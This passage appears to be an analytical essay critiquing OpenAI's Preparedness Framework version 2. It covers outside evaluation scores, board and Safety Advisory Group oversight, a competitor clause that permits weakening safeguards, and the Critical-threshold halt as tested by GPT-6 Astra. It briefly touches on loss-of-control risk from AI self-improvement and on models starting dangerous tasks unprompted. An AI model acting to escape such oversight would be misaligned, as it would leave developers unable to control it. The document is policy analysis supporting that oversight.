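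Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% for outside replication of its capability evaluations, because OpenAI can choose whether to involve outsiders. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, though its arrangements are also discretionary. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. OpenAI's firmest remaining promise of outside scrutiny is to have third parties regularly audit its security for High models. It doesn't require an audit of whether it judged a model's abilities correctly.

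### Who can say no

OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, and no other company scored more than 25% for a committee of this kind. Stelling and colleagues liked how clearly OpenAI set out the group's job. They gave 50% for the group's power to challenge management, because leadership can make decisions without it. OpenAI also scored 90% for oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

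Leadership could already bypass the group under the Beta version, so the revision didn't create that weakness, but it did weaken the board's position in small ways. In 2023, OpenAI said that leadership would consult the board when appointing the group's members, and that the board would receive the monthly risk report and would get appropriate documents without having to ask. In version 2, leadership appoints the members, and the text doesn't mention consulting the board. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. A specialised committee may well use its powers better than a full board would, but it needs to know there is something to ask about before it requests a report. The change log describes these edits only as clarifying the governance process.

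### The competitor clause

The clause on marginal risk is the only one of the five changes that lets OpenAI lower a safeguard it has already promised. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and doesn't use comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then reduce the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on these conditions:

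1. It judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

The second condition is valuable because it stops OpenAI from using the clause quietly. The third is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still lets safeguards weaken gradually. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, with hardly any safeguards. OpenAI could relax its own safeguards until they were only somewhat better than the rival's. A third company with a similar clause could then choose safeguards weaker than OpenAI's but slightly better than the rival's. OpenAI and the third company would each still be more careful than another developer, but all three companies would have dangerous models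 with weak safeguards.

The first condition may not stop this, even though it concerns overall risk. Each company would measure its contribution against a level of risk that the others had already raised, so each addition could look small.

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should set its safeguards by a risk tolerance fixed in advance, but that this clause makes OpenAI's tolerance depend on what other companies do. They scored OpenAI 25% on showing that its safeguards keep risk within acceptable limits, and say that adding the clause lowered that score. The Anthropic policy they rated had a similar provision, and Google DeepMind added one when it revised its own policy.

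They also cite the best-known reply, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. For misuse, this concern is not only commercial. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, refusing him prevents little harm, while strict safeguards still hinder legitimate biologists.

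The reply is much weaker for a model that causes harm by itself. Another company's badly controlled model doesn't make OpenAI's safer, and two such models are more dangerous than one. OpenAI could easily have limited the clause to misuse, but it covers every Tracked Category, including AI self-improvement, where OpenAI names loss of control as one of the dangers.

Competitors are also a factor in ordinary decisions, where the three conditions don't apply. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning comparable models that other companies have released and the safeguards on them. This wording leaves room for the group to accept weaker protection as "sufficient" because similar help is available elsewhere, without OpenAI declaring an adjustment. It is unclear whether the group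 would do so.

### The halt at Critical and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's firmest-sounding commitment is to halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 50% for this, which they describe as the joint highest score. (A table in their appendix has 25%, but only 50% is consistent with the total they published for OpenAI's risk analysis.) They found the halt clear but noted that OpenAI says nothing about withdrawing a model already in use. The closest it comes is a promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working.

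The first real test of the rule was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. Three statements in version 2 are relevant to the case, and some are much stronger than others.

The weakest case is OpenAI's apparently unmet expectation that it would update the framework first, because OpenAI expected to do this but didn't promise to.

Another is the halt, which ends when OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI doesn't have to publish the specification, and version 2 contains no Critical standard to compare it with, since the safeguards and security practices in its appendix are for High models. If OpenAI had set a standard internally before Astra crossed the threshold, the rule wouldn't have required a pause. Otherwise, the halt should have begun when the model crossed the threshold, which may have been some time before the announcement.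 OpenAI's compliance therefore depends on what standard it set and whether it set it before Astra crossed the threshold, and version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to disclose the date of either event.

The strongest statement is that a Critical model must have, even during development, safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. This requires working protections as well as a plan for them, but the standard is again "sufficiently", and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether the safeguards meet it.

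The Beta version would have been easier to check because a model that scored "critical" before mitigation had to meet a score limit before OpenAI could release it or develop it further, except for work that improved safety. OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that such a model wouldn't start critically dangerous tasks unless told to. A model could have passed the tests without being safe, but OpenAI would have had to score Astra, and independent auditors would have had to check the score.
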